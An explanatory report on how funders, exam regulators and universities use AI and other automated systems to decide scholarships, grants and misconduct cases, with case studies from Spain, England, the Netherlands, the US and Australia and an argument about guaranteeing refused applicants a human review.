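# Human review and appeal of AI decisions on scholarships, grants and credentials

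## How software decides who qualifies, and what a refused applicant can ask for

Some universities, foundations, research funders and examining bodies now use software to help decide who receives a scholarship, grant or qualification. This software includes AI models that read essays, research proposals and financial documents. An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or shapes through a score, rank, classification or recommendation. The term covers refusals that a program sends by itself and refusals that it recommends for an employee to approve. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system to decide about people, and the developer is the organisation that builds or supplies it. Adverse outcomes include refusals and the withdrawal or material reduction of something the person applied for or already held.

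An applicant who receives an unfavorable decision may be able to ask for human review or an appeal, though some selection schemes offer neither. In human review, a person re-examines the decision after the organization using the software has made it, usually because the applicant asked. An appeal is more formal, with stated grounds, a deadline and a reviewer who can change the result.

Funders say they are turning to software mainly because of the number of applications they receive. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reported that applications to 12 funders were on average 57% higher in 2025 than in 2022, according to an analysis by the Research on Research Institute. The institute linked the rise to academics using generative AI to write their bids.

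### One application, from upload to refusal

In an invented example, a state scholarship programme offers $5,000 awards to students whose family income is below $60,000. Its software refuses 4,000 of 10,000 applications as ineligible. One refused student's family earns $52,000 a year, but the software misread their bank statement and recorded an income of $78,000 because it counted transfers from the parents' own savings account as earnings.

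The mistake happened during data collection. The student filled in a form and uploaded the statement, and the software turned several pages of transactions into one number, 78,000. Because that was above the rule's limit of 60,000, the system marked the student ineligible. The comparison was correct, so an engineer who checked only the rule would find no error. A system that judges essays or research proposals would produce a score at this stage, and the deployer would then apply either a threshold (everyone below 60 points is rejected) or a ranking (the top 200 applicants advance).

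Staff then sign off on the decisions. An official may open every file, open a sample, or approve all 4,000 refusals as a single list. Spending five minutes on each file would take about 330 hours, more than eight weeks of full-time work for one person, so approving the list is tempting. Finally, the programme sends the student a notice. She can see the error at once if the notice gives the $78,000 figure, but if it mentions only "the income requirement", she may well conclude that her family earns too much.

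Real schemes involve people at different stages. A scholarship review workflow presented by the Selby Foundation (2026) begins with an online application platform and an identity check. An automated filter then removes applicants who miss conditions such as a minimum grade average or residency, and a language tool checks the essays for grammar and fit with the scholarship's goals. The remaining applications then go to reviewers. The foundation recommends that AI assist human judgement, not replace it, especially on essays. But reviewers never see an application that the filter wrongly removes unless staff also check the filter's refusals.

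A British grant competition in 2026 had the same gap. CRANE (2026), a publicly funded network of cyber security researchers, invited proposals for pilot projects worth up to £50,000 each. Full proposals were due by 31 July, an award panel was to meet in early September, and CRANE expected to announce results by 11 September. It warned applicants that it might use AI tools in the initial assessment, but promised that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that panel members would make the final ranking decisions. According to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026), AI then rejected half of the proposals before any person had read them. The promise about the final ranking did not protect proposals rejected before that stage. The call included an email address for questions but no appeal procedure. After academics protested,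 CRANE agreed to redo the review for all applicants, as Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported on 5 October.

### Where funders and universities use AI now

The best-documented system belongs to the "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity that funds biomedical research in Spain and Portugal. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024), written by people from the foundation and its technical suppliers, describes how it works. Three language models, trained on proposals from earlier years and the scores from 1 to 8 that expert reviewers gave them, read the full text of each new proposal. Each model sorts the proposal into a bottom, middle or top class; in the 2023 round, the bottom class meant a score below 5.54. The system flags a proposal for removal only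 if all three models independently put it in the bottom class. Two people with experience of the foundation's selection committees then check every flagged proposal. If either has a reasonable doubt, the proposal goes on to full expert review like the rest.

Before relying on the system, the foundation ran it alongside its ordinary 2022 competition, without letting it affect the results, and compared its flags with the experts' choices. The three models all flagged the same 116 of 546 proposals for removal, and human checkers restored 30 of those. None of the 30 reached the final interviews. One proposal that both checkers agreed to discard won funding in the ordinary competition. If the system had been in use, the team would have lost a grant worth hundreds of thousands of euros. The flags still did better than chance, since with a success rate of around 5%, a random batch of 116 proposals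 would have contained about six winners.

Carbonell Cortés and colleagues suspect that the checkers had an incentive to go along with the machine. This would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. A simpler problem is that a quick reading can miss an unusual project even without an algorithm's influence. The foundation had mixed 13 proposals that no model had flagged for removal into the checkers' pile, and both checkers discarded one of those too, although it later won funding. Both of the discarded winners looked quite unlike the foundation's typical successes.

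In the 2023 competition, the system was used for actual selection. It flagged 98 of 493 proposals, and the checkers restored 35 and confirmed the removal of 63. Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, a summary of a *Nature* news report, describes a later round with similar proportions. The system flagged 122 of 714 applications, of which the checkers restored 46 and rejected 76. In the end, 34 projects were funded, the same number as in the 2025 round in CaixaResearch's *Results of the Call*. In both rounds, people overruled more than a third of the system's recommendations, so the review was not a formality. But nobody knows how many of the rejected proposals would have won, because proposals rejected at this stage in actual use never receive a full expert review.

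Most funders have been more cautious. DORA (2026), which campaigns for fairer research assessment, gathered funders to compare their practice and found that most prohibit AI in scientific triage, while several use it for administrative matching. The Global Research Council (2025), an association of national funding agencies, holds that humans should make the final decisions on proposals. On 10 September 2026, when CRANE's own competition was almost over, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that supports CRANE, announced that it would begin with a retrospective trial. The trial, planned as one of eight changes to UKRI's assessments, would compare AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made (UKRI, 2026).

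Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, tested how well language models can stand in for reviewers by having six openly downloadable models score 2,267 recent applications to two British research councils. The best model's scores had an average correlation of 0.19 with those of individual reviewers (1 would mean perfect agreement on the order of the applications, and 0 none). The reviewers' correlation with one another was only 0.24. The gap was much wider at the final panel stage, where the correlation was 0.14 between the model and individual panel members and 0.38 among the members themselves. Yusuf concluded that such scores might help to pick out the weakest proposals early on but are too weak to replace the panel. The largest models tested had 32 billion parameters, and stronger ones may do better. But a better model would not change the low agreement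 among human reviewers, which makes it hard to say what a "correct" score would be.

For examinations and credentials, the closest recent case comes from university admissions. Applicants to Virginia Tech write four short essays, and until 2025 two people scored each one. Fortune (2025) reported that an AI model had replaced one of the two readers. A second person reads an essay only if the model's score and the human reader's differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale. Every essay still has a human reader, which half of CRANE's applicants did not have at first. But the university trained its model on past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric. If the model has picked up the habits of earlier readers, it may agree with a human reader when both are wrong, and no second person would then check the score.

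### Fixed conditions and limited places

The invented scholarship programme makes an eligibility decision, which depends on whether a person meets fixed conditions, regardless of who else has applied. A bank statement can show whether the student's family earns less than $60,000. Suppose for now that the state pays everyone who qualifies. Correcting the error then costs $5,000, and no other student loses anything.

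In a competitive selection, the number of awards is limited, so giving one to an applicant means denying it to another. For the 2026 round of the "la Caixa" Foundation's health research competition, CaixaResearch's *Results of the Call* lists 800 proposals, 90 preselected and 32 funded. The awards averaged about €800,000. If a team shows after the results that a reviewer misread its budget, the foundation can correct the score, but the new score may still be too low for funding. If it is high enough, the foundation must find about €800,000 more or withdraw an award from a team that did nothing wrong.

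A mistake in a competitive result is also harder to prove. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues found that proposals in the foundation's 2020 round moved by an average of 3.79 places out of 12 between the written reviews and the interviews. Some people who had checked the flagged proposals suggested a lottery among all proposals that passed the first screening. The foundation declined, partly because about 30% of the proposals that reach expert review are still immature.

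Deployers can blur the line between the two kinds of decision. The foundation calls its checkers "eligibility reviewers", and they work at the stage where staff would normally look for missing documents or the wrong research field. But the models predict how well experts would score a proposal, which is a judgement of merit. An applicant who is told a document was missing can produce it, but it is much less clear how they could answer a prediction that their proposal resembles earlier failures.

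### Six kinds of recourse

People often use "human in the loop" or "right to appeal" for several different protections. The student with the misread bank statement might encounter six of them, and not all of them would get her the award.

Human oversight means that people monitor a running system and can disregard, override or stop it. It can prevent thousands of errors at once, and applicants don't have to ask for it. In 2023, for example, the Spanish checkers restored 35 proposals. But overseers rely on what the system shows them. An official who sees only "income $78,000, ineligible" has no reason to object, and the student has no chance to speak.

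An explanation does not reverse a refusal, but it can help the applicant challenge it. Given the figure of $78,000, she would know exactly what to dispute. Explanations of AI judgements are less dependable than that figure. MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures, reviewed its first year of AI screening in *Did AI Get It Right?* When the AI and the human reviewers both rejected an entry, the reviewers found at least one of the AI's stated reasons incorrect 53% of the time. They judged 63% of its longer written rationales clear and accurate enough to send to applicants. So a justified refusal can come with a false reason, and disproving that reason does not necessarily show that the refusal was wrong.

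With data correction, the programme replaces $78,000 with $52,000 in its records. This addresses the student's main problem, but someone still has to run the decision again before the programme can make an award. Correction is also little use against a judgement of quality, because a low essay mark is not a factual entry that a document can disprove.

In an internal human review, a person inside the same organisation can open the bank statement, add up the earnings and reverse the refusal. This is usually the quickest remedy for an error like this one. The reviewer normally has to apply the programme's existing rules, so a family that really earns $61,000 will get the same answer. A reviewer who receives only the extracted figure will probably repeat the mistake.

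Carbonell Cortés and colleagues' main concern about the Spanish system was that applicants could neither contest a removal that the checkers had confirmed nor revise the proposal and resubmit it. The foundation's traditional peer review had no appeal either, but they argued that the AI step changes the situation, because the checkers read only superficially and have a reason to agree with the machine. They recommended that the foundation create an appeal. In its guidelines for a 2026 HealthCare Research call, the “la Caixa” Foundation tells applicants that it will email them if they fail the eligibility stage, and that it will allow no redress or appeal.

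An independent appeal goes to a body that does not answer to the deployer, such as an ombudsman or a tribunal. Depending on its powers, that body may replace the decision, order a new one or only recommend a remedy. Independence matters most when the deployer would have to admit a fault in its own system. But outside bodies are often reluctant to re-mark an examination or re-rank research proposals, and tend to check whether the deployer followed its own procedure and considered the right evidence.

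In a court claim, a judge decides whether the deployer broke the law, but usually not who deserved a scholarship. The court may be able to annul the refusal, award compensation or order the state to change how it reads bank statements, which could help many of the other 3,999 refused applicants. A lawsuit can easily cost more than the $5,000 at stake, and the judgment may come after the academic year the money was meant to pay for.

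## Four cases in which students and grant holders could not get an error corrected

Recourse is useful to a refused applicant only if six conditions are met. She must learn of the decision (notice) and the grounds for it (reasons). The rules must let her bring the challenge herself (standing) and must admit evidence that bears on the mistake. Someone with the power to change the result must then review the case, and must do so while the result still matters. People took part in all four processes described here, but each process lacked at least one of these conditions. Only two involved AI in the current sense. The other two used a statistical model and a simple points system, but investigators have had years to work out what went wrong with them.

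### England's A-level grades in 2020

On 18 March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, still had to produce A-level grades, the school-leaving results that universities base their offers on. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the aim was to give each student the grade they would most likely have achieved in the exam.

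Teachers proposed a grade for every student and ranked the students in each subject from strongest to weakest. Ofqual expected the proposed grades to be generous, so it designed a model to standardise them. For each subject in each school, the model started from the distribution of grades the school's students had achieved in recent years. It moved that distribution up or down if the 2020 students had done better or worse in their earlier exams than their predecessors. It then assigned the resulting grades to students in the order teachers had ranked them.

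Suppose a school entered 20 students for chemistry, and the model predicted two A*s, four As, six Bs, five Cs and three Ds. The student ranked seventh got a B, even if her teacher had proposed an A and kept a folder of her A-grade work. The teacher's proposed grades had no influence in a class of this size. They counted fully only in classes of about five students or fewer, and partly in classes of up to about 15, because a few past results are a poor basis for prediction.

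On results day, 13 August, about 39% of A-level grades were lower than the teachers had proposed, mostly by a single grade. Not all of these were errors, because teachers had proposed much higher grades than students had achieved in any earlier year, and even a very good method would have lowered many of them. But the model's only information about which individuals deserved a lower grade was their place in the ranking. Students also had little time to study the method, because Ofqual did not publish its detailed description until results day, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records.

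According to Ofqual's guide for students and parents, *Summer 2020 grades for GCSE, AS and A level* (2020), a student could ask her school to check whether it had submitted the wrong data, but only the school could take the matter to the exam board. A school could appeal if someone had made a data error, or if its past results were a bad guide to the 2020 group, for example because a boys' school had started to admit girls. Neither students nor schools could challenge the teachers' ranking on academic grounds.

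So the student in seventh place had no right to appeal, and her folder of work did not count as evidence. Two days before the results, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, promised that a good mark in a mock exam could support an appeal. Ofqual published rules for such appeals on Saturday 15 August and withdrew them the same evening.

Even a sympathetic reviewer would have found her case difficult. An exam grade normally depends on what the candidate wrote, so it resembles an eligibility decision, but the model had turned it into a competitive selection within each class. To give the seventh student an A, the exam board would have had to take one from a classmate or allow the school more As than the model predicted.

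Ofqual maintained that the grading was not automated decision-making. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, reported in August 2020 that, according to Ofqual, teachers and exam board officers took part in the decisions on grades. The claim had some substance, since the teachers' ranking mattered a great deal, but the teachers did their part before the model ran, and the process had no later step in which a person compared a student's grade with her work.

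On 17 August, four days after results day, the government and Ofqual abandoned the standardised grades. Each student received the teachers' grade or the calculated grade, whichever was higher. Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* attributes the change to a lack of public confidence in the process. Universities had been filling places in the meantime, so some students received the higher grade after the place had been filled. Under the new policy, a student whose teacher had underrated her still could not appeal against that judgement.

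### Fraud checks on Dutch student grants

Students in the Netherlands receive a larger basic grant if they live away from their parents. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Students discriminated against by DUO to receive compensation*, the difference is currently €2,300 a year, and some students claim the higher amount while secretly living at home. DUO, the agency that pays the grants, used a risk profile to look for these students.

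According to an account published by the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of the Dutch parliament, the checks began with a computer that assigned risk points to every student with the higher grant, based on age, type of education and distance from the parents' home. It then placed each student in one of six risk categories. DUO employees went through the list, looked at each student's living situation and decided whom to investigate further. Inspectors visited the selected students at home. If they concluded that a student did not live there, DUO reclaimed money and could impose a fine.

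The Dutch government's *Kabinetsreactie onderzoek naar controleproces uitwonendenbeurs* stressed that DUO had used neither AI nor machine learning, and that nationality had never been part of the selection model. The model could still discriminate because students with a migration background usually live closer to their parents, so they more often got points for a short distance, as NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024) explained. Students in vocational education also got more points than those at universities. DUO later found that the statistical link between type of education and misuse of the grant was too weak, and the government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that the criterion had not been justified. PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) reported that DUO had never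 evaluated how well the algorithm worked.

The employees who chose from the list were the human safeguard, but they may have added to the discrimination. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reported figures from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, showing that among students whom the profile rated as low risk, inspectors visited those of non-European descent more often than the others. Because these students had similarly low scores, the profile cannot easily explain the difference, which suggests that it arose at the desk stage. Some of it could still come from living situations that looked suspicious for other reasons.

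A student who received a fine could object and go to court, and many did. Journalists who investigated the checks spoke to 32 lawyers who had represented students in 376 cases, according to Dutch News' *Students who faced discrimination by Duo to get compensation*. The court had real power over the fine, and the main question was whether the student really lived at the address. The evidence against her could be very thin, as Erasmus Magazine noted, but disputing it did not tell her why DUO had picked her. A letter to parliament had contained DUO's criteria, but it did not show any student her own score. She could hardly have known from a single file that her visit was part of a pattern.

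The journalists reported the pattern in June 2023. The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, immediately stopped the use of the risk profile, and DUO has since checked a random sample of students, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer. In March 2024, after an investigation by the consultancy PwC, Dijkgraaf apologised for indirect discrimination, meaning that neutral-looking criteria had disadvantaged one group. A former student quoted in Amnesty International's *Roekeloze risicoprofilering* (2024) was disappointed that such a large organisation had apparently not taken the problem seriously.

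Erasmus Magazine's *10,000 students to receive compensation after discriminatory fraud checks* reported that the government had set aside €61 million to repay about 10,000 people whom DUO had fined since 2012. The first people fined had waited more than a decade. The refunds went to everyone DUO had fined, presumably including some students who had cheated. After so many years, it would have been very hard to separate them from the rest. The government later added compensation of up to €2,000 each for students who had undergone the discriminatory checks, with a budget of €80 million, according to Delta's *€2,000 in compensation for discrimination by DUO*. That would cover 40,000 full payments, so the budget allows for many more people than DUO fined.

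### The humanities grants that DOGE cancelled

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds work in history, literature and related fields. In April 2025 it terminated more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. The Authors Guild (2026), a writers' organisation that sued over the terminations, pointed out that some grant holders had already given up other income or taken leave from their jobs to use the awards.

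The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, did most of the selection. One of its staff, Justin Fox, submitted the descriptions of 1,162 grants to ChatGPT, according to court exhibits in the American Historical Association's *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit* (2026). For each one, he asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. The answer had to begin with yes or no and stay under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI or check how the chatbot interpreted the term, the Authors Guild reported. ChatGPT answered yes for studies of ancient Jewish texts and of the plastics industry. DOGE staff also searched for keywords such as "gay" and "tribal", but not for "white" or "heterosexual", according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

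It is not clear how many grants were decided on the chatbot's answers. NEH employees had also rated grants for their involvement with DEI. The cancellations covered nearly all the grants awarded under President Biden, according to Andrew Porwancher, a grant holder, in *Plaintiff's Emergency Motion to Compel Compliance with the Court's July 25 Order* (2025). So a grant holder who could prove that ChatGPT had misread her project might still have lost the money.

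She would not have known about ChatGPT in the first place. In the termination notice, now in the court record as McDonald (2026), the agency's acting chairman Michael McDonald wrote that "exceptional circumstances" made the normal notification process impossible. The notice ended with an email address for "only urgent questions", which belonged to DOGE, and messages sent there did not reach the NEH, according to the National Humanities Alliance's *DOGE Rescinds NEH Grants* (2025).

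The NEH's general terms for awards to organisations provided for an appeal to its senior deputy chairman, although the Authors Guild says that grant holders had no opportunity to appeal. The Association for Computers and the Humanities' *Example Appeals Language* (2025) collected letters that grant holders could adapt. McDonald's notice referred to changed priorities without explaining what they were, and relied on an executive order that does not mention the NEH. The letter writers had no figure or criterion to dispute, so they mostly had to argue that their projects were valuable in general and that the agency owed them an explanation.

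There is also good reason to doubt that the senior deputy chairman, who would have heard an internal appeal, could have helped. That official ranked below McDonald, who had himself failed to persuade DOGE. McDonald had told DOGE that many of its rationales "mischaracterized" the grants, but he conceded in an email, "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". He and a colleague, Adam Wolfson, had drawn up a list of grants to keep. After the terminations, the head of the NEH's research division wrote that the agency had been unable to reinstate five fellowships.

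The courts had more power but took longer. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, scholars and their organisations sued in May 2025, and in July Judge Colleen McMahon put the grant cancellations on hold for individual grantees. The government at first produced only 23 documents from the NEH. After McMahon ordered a fuller search in December, it handed over about 3,700 more in January 2026. The people affected therefore learned much of the reasoning behind the cancellations through a lawsuit, at least nine months after the notices.

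On 7 May 2026, 13 months after the terminations, McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs, holding that the terminations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection and that DOGE had no authority to make them. The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this argument, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument", according to the Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*. If the NEH or any other deployer could blame its software in this way, applicants would have nobody to hold responsible.

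McMahon ordered the government to rescind the terminations but did not order it to pay. The Authors Guild warned its members that getting the money might require a separate suit in the Court of Federal Claims. On 6 July 2026 the government appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. In August McMahon ordered the government to hold back 2.5% of the grant money for possible lawyers' fees; the plaintiffs had asked for 15%. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing at the end of August, and the Constitutional Accountability Center describes the appeal as under consideration.

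Porwancher had sued separately in Washington, and on 25 July 2025 a court barred the NEH from treating his grant as terminated. A week later, on the day his funding period began, the agency terminated it again. It now gave a reason, saying that the book did not fit two of its priorities. In his court filing, which gives only his side, Porwancher replied that neither priority had applied to the competition, in which he was one of 25 winners among 283 applicants, and that the book fitted both anyway. A reviewer who can cancel a refusal but cannot stop the deployer from repeating it on new grounds may leave the applicant no better off.

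### An AI detector at Australian Catholic University

Australian Catholic University (ACU) checked students' work with Turnitin, a program that many universities use to find plagiarism. In 2023 Turnitin added a detector that estimates how much of a text was written by AI. The consequences of a misconduct case range from compulsory training to exclusion and, in extremely serious cases, the loss of a degree, according to ACU's *General Academic Integrity matters*.

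ACU registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them concerning AI, according to internal documents described in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025). Tania Broadley, the university's deputy vice-chancellor, called these figures "substantially overstated" and said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation. If both the total and that share were right, the university dismissed about 1,500 referrals.

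The figures are hard to reconcile, though, because Broadley also said that only about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI. If 90% of referrals were about AI, the other half of the breaches would have had to come from the remaining 10%, so confirmed breaches could not exceed 20% of referrals. With a quarter dismissed, more than half of all cases would have ended in some other way or not at all. Perhaps the internal documents did overstate the share of AI cases, or perhaps many suspicions of AI use ended in a finding of some other offence. Either way, the share of dismissals is not an error rate, because some students may have accepted a penalty they did not deserve, and a dismissal for lack of evidence does not prove that a student wrote the text alone.

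ACU's written rules were sensible. Its *Turnitin AI detection false positive risks* told staff to look for other signs of AI use and to take extreme care with scores below 20%. Its later *Turnitin enhanced similarity report* said that the detector's result could not be the sole evidence for an allegation, and that the university's integrity team would dismiss any case without further indications. Broadley said that the team did so. But emails and documents that Bergin obtained indicated that the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone.

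One paramedic student faced a report that attributed 84% of an essay to AI. When the student asked for further evidence, the university sent a copy of the same essay without the coloured highlighting. In an ordinary plagiarism case, staff and students can compare the essay with the copied source, but a detector's percentage gives them nothing to compare. The student supplied dozens of pages of evidence, and integrity officers asked other students for handwritten notes and internet search histories. ACU says it no longer asks for these. In effect, the students had to prove that they had not used AI, without being able to examine the basis of the reports against them.

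At Australian Catholic University (ACU), each case went to an academic integrity officer, who could dismiss it for lack of evidence, according to the university's *Introducing SAMMS* (SAMMS is its system for tracking misconduct cases). Officers did dismiss cases, but the university had too few staff for the number of referrals. It told one student that ten weeks was "well within the timeframe allowed" for issuing an infringement, and cited the high volume of cases.

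Madeleine, a nursing student in her final year, waited six months for the university to clear her of wrongdoing. Her transcript read "results withheld" while she was applying for graduate positions, and she did not get one. Bergin reports that Madeleine believes the incomplete transcript was part of the reason. The employers' reasons are unknown, but her inference is plausible, since most nursing jobs required a graduate year. Being cleared did not reopen that year's applications. A rule that released provisional results during an investigation would have prevented much of the damage, even if the investigation had taken just as long.

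In March 2025 ACU stopped using the detector because it had found the tool ineffective. The university had known of problems for more than a year, according to its own documents. Broadley said investigations had not always been timely and the university regretted the effect on some students.

### The missing elements side by side

ACU was the only one of the four deployers whose reviewers cleared many people individually. In England and the Netherlands, the correction came from a political decision that covered everyone, after public protest or press reports. The ruling on the NEH's grants came from a class action. Group-wide corrections like these do little for a student with an unusual problem, such as a wrong ranking by a teacher.

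| Element | A-level grades, 2020 | DUO checks, 2012–2023 | NEH grants, 2025 | ACU misconduct cases, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Present | Present for the fine, missing for the risk score | Missing: no warning before termination | Late: often at the end of the semester |
| Reasons | Partial: a general method, published on results day | Missing for the selection | Missing until the lawsuit | Partial: a percentage and highlighted text |
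| Standing to appeal | Missing: only schools could appeal | Present | Present on paper | Present |
| Admissible evidence | Missing: the student's own work did not count | Partial: students could dispute their address, but not the unseen score | Partial: letters allowed, but no clear ground to rebut | Partial: students had to prove their innocence |
| Reviewer with power | Missing for the grade itself | Present for the fine | Missing inside the agency, present in court | Present |
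| Time | Partial: reversed in four days, too late for some university places | Missing: more than ten years for the earliest cases | Missing: 13 months to a ruling, then an appeal | Missing: six months in one case |
| Human nominally involved | Teachers and exam board officers | DUO desk staff and inspectors | NEH staff and acting chairman | Teaching staff and integrity officers |

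## The argument for a guaranteed route to a human, premise by premise

After the failures in England, the Netherlands, the United States and Australia, it is tempting to conclude that every refused applicant should be able to reach a human. Deployers can object that reviews cost money, that reviewers make mistakes of their own, and that they owe nobody a scholarship in the first place. An argument for a guaranteed route has to meet these objections. It has five premises:

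1. Any general rule or model misjudges some individuals.
2. A wrong refusal can cause a serious loss that is hard to reverse.
3. The refused person often has information that the system lacks.
4. A human reviewer can weigh that information and change the result.
5. The deployer can bear the cost.

If all five premises are true of a scheme, the deployer should guarantee a human review to anyone who receives an adverse automated decision. Some schemes fit the premises better than others.

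### Every system gets some people wrong

A rule uses a few facts to stand in for what the scheme is meant to assess. An income limit of $60,000 stands in for need, and it shuts out a family that earns $61,000 and has large medical bills. A model trained on past applications may give no weight to a feature that matters for only a handful of people. The data can also be wrong, and a software error can affect many more families than an official's misreading of one bank statement. A program that counts transfers from savings as earnings will do so for every family that moves money between its own accounts.

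People misjudge applicants too. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago and a leading critic of such guarantees, goes further in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), arguing that a mistaken decision is not in itself a wrong. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, not certainty, so a society that uses them accepts that they will convict some innocent people. In Huq's view, we should ask whether the system that judged an applicant was flawed, not whether it got her case wrong.

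But criminal courts also hear appeals. We can accept that a process will make some errors that nobody has identified without accepting that an error should stand once someone has pointed it out. This premise does apply equally to human decision-makers, so it is as good a reason to review the refusals of a foundation whose staff read every file. Automation makes review more urgent because the errors come in batches and the official who signs the refusals may not have opened any of the files.

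### How much an applicant loses

A person who is refused can lose a career or merely be inconvenienced. American courts have had to decide how serious a loss must be before the government owes a person a hearing. The US Constitution forbids the government to deprive anyone of liberty or property without "due process of law", which usually means notice and some kind of hearing. The rule applies to state scholarship programmes and public universities, but generally not to private foundations.

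The most generous decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City was ending welfare payments to people it considered ineligible. It gave them seven days' notice with reasons, and they could send a written statement to a senior official. If that official agreed with the decision, the payments stopped, and recipients could get a full hearing only afterwards. The Court held that this was too late, because an eligible person could lose "the very means by which to live while he waits". The city had to hold a hearing first, at which recipients could speak in person, question witnesses and bring a lawyer. The person deciding had to be impartial, give reasons, and have had no part in the original decision. The Court found written statements inadequate, partly because many recipients could not write well and partly because someone writing a letter cannot respond to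 whatever the official seems to find important.

Few scholarships are a matter of survival. A $5,000 award may decide whether a student enrols, or only whether she takes out a larger loan. A first-time applicant also has a legal problem that the welfare recipients did not, because she has not yet received the award.

A state university in Wisconsin hired David Roth to teach political science for one year, then did not rehire him and gave no reason. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court said that the importance of the job to Roth did not settle whether due process applied. He had to have "a legitimate claim of entitlement" to the job, and needing, wanting or hoping for it was not enough. His appointment ended on 30 June and no rule promised a renewal, so the university owed him neither reasons nor a hearing.

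Suppose a state university gives ten fellowships a year to the applicants it finds most promising. A first-time applicant, however talented, is in much the same position as Roth. A programme that pays every student below an income limit is different, because its rules give a claim to anyone who meets them. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Roth* that the New York welfare recipients had a right to a hearing even though they had not yet proved that they were eligible. It also cited an older case about a tax board that admitted people to practise before it under published conditions. In that case, the Court had said that a refused applicant was due notice and a hearing, even though the rules left the board some discretion. That is encouraging for people who apply for licences and other credentials. But the welfare recipients were already receiving money, and *Roth* says that the protection of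 property covers benefits a person has "already acquired". A new applicant therefore cannot be sure of constitutional protection, even under fixed conditions. A student whose university withdraws a scholarship halfway through its promised term has a much better case.

The Court added that Roth's case would have been different if the university had accused him of dishonesty or barred him from all other state university posts. This distinction is also useful outside the law, because losing one award among many is less serious than being found to have cheated or being refused a qualification that an occupation requires.

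*Roth* does not refute the argument for a guarantee, because the Court expressly took no view on whether giving reasons or a hearing would be wise. The university's silence could also have hidden retaliation. Roth had publicly criticised its administration and said this was why he lost his job. Justice William Douglas pointed out in dissent that without reasons and a chance to answer them, a teacher could challenge such a motive only by suing. An applicant who gets no reasons from a funder is in the same position.

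### What the applicant knows and the software does not

The student with the misread bank statement knows that $26,000 of her family's recorded income came out of her parents' savings. She can tell the scholarship office this today, though a better program might have worked it out from the statement. Huq discusses a comparable case from a book by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor of Arkansas, and she could not get federal housing assistance. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into the result.

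Huq accepts that such cases are troubling but doubts that they justify a general right. Many schemes allow only a fixed list of facts to count. If the speed limit is 50 miles per hour, a driver gains nothing by explaining why 60 was safe, and a family that earns $61,000 gains nothing by explaining its medical bills. That family is asking for mercy, which Huq considers a poor basis for a right because nobody is entitled to it. This seems correct, but it does not apply to the student's case, because income already counts under the rule and the programme has the wrong figure.

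A more serious difficulty is that people without a good case will appeal too. Huq calls them the Elizabeth Taylors, and a reviewer who cannot tell them from the Catherine Taylors will replace some correct refusals with mistaken awards. How often this happens depends on how easily the evidence can be checked. The student can show $26,000 leaving one account and arriving in another, and a reviewer can check both bank statements in a few minutes, but a complaint about an essay mark is much harder to check.

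One way to limit weak appeals would be to admit only applicants who narrowly missed the threshold. Huq considers this and is still sceptical. It would work particularly badly for data errors. The software put the student $18,000 over the limit, which looks like a clear refusal, and a larger misreading would have made it look even clearer. A narrow miss suggests that a small change in the facts would alter the result, but it does not show whether the software recorded those facts correctly.

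Huq also worries about who appeals. *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, his short essay in Psyche, uses the English A-level grades as an example. Wealthier families are better at appealing, so individual appeals would probably raise more of their children's grades. Nobody appeals against a grade that is too high, so any undeserved advantage that richer schools received from the model would remain. Appeals could therefore correct many individual grades and still make the overall results less fair. Making appeals free and simple would reduce wealthier families' advantage in appealing, but correcting grades that are too high would require someone to check the results of people who have no reason to complain.

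### Whether a reviewer makes the decision better

Even with new information, reviewers may do more harm than good. Huq cites research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954 in which simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes better than professionals did. In several studies of criminal justice, probation officers who overrode a formula's estimate of the risk of reoffending made the predictions less accurate. After the Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) makes a similar criticism of government policy in general, at a time when human oversight had become central to regulation around the world. Even Solove and Matsumi (2024), who doubt that algorithms are ready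 to make decisions about people, concede that humans often review algorithmic output badly.

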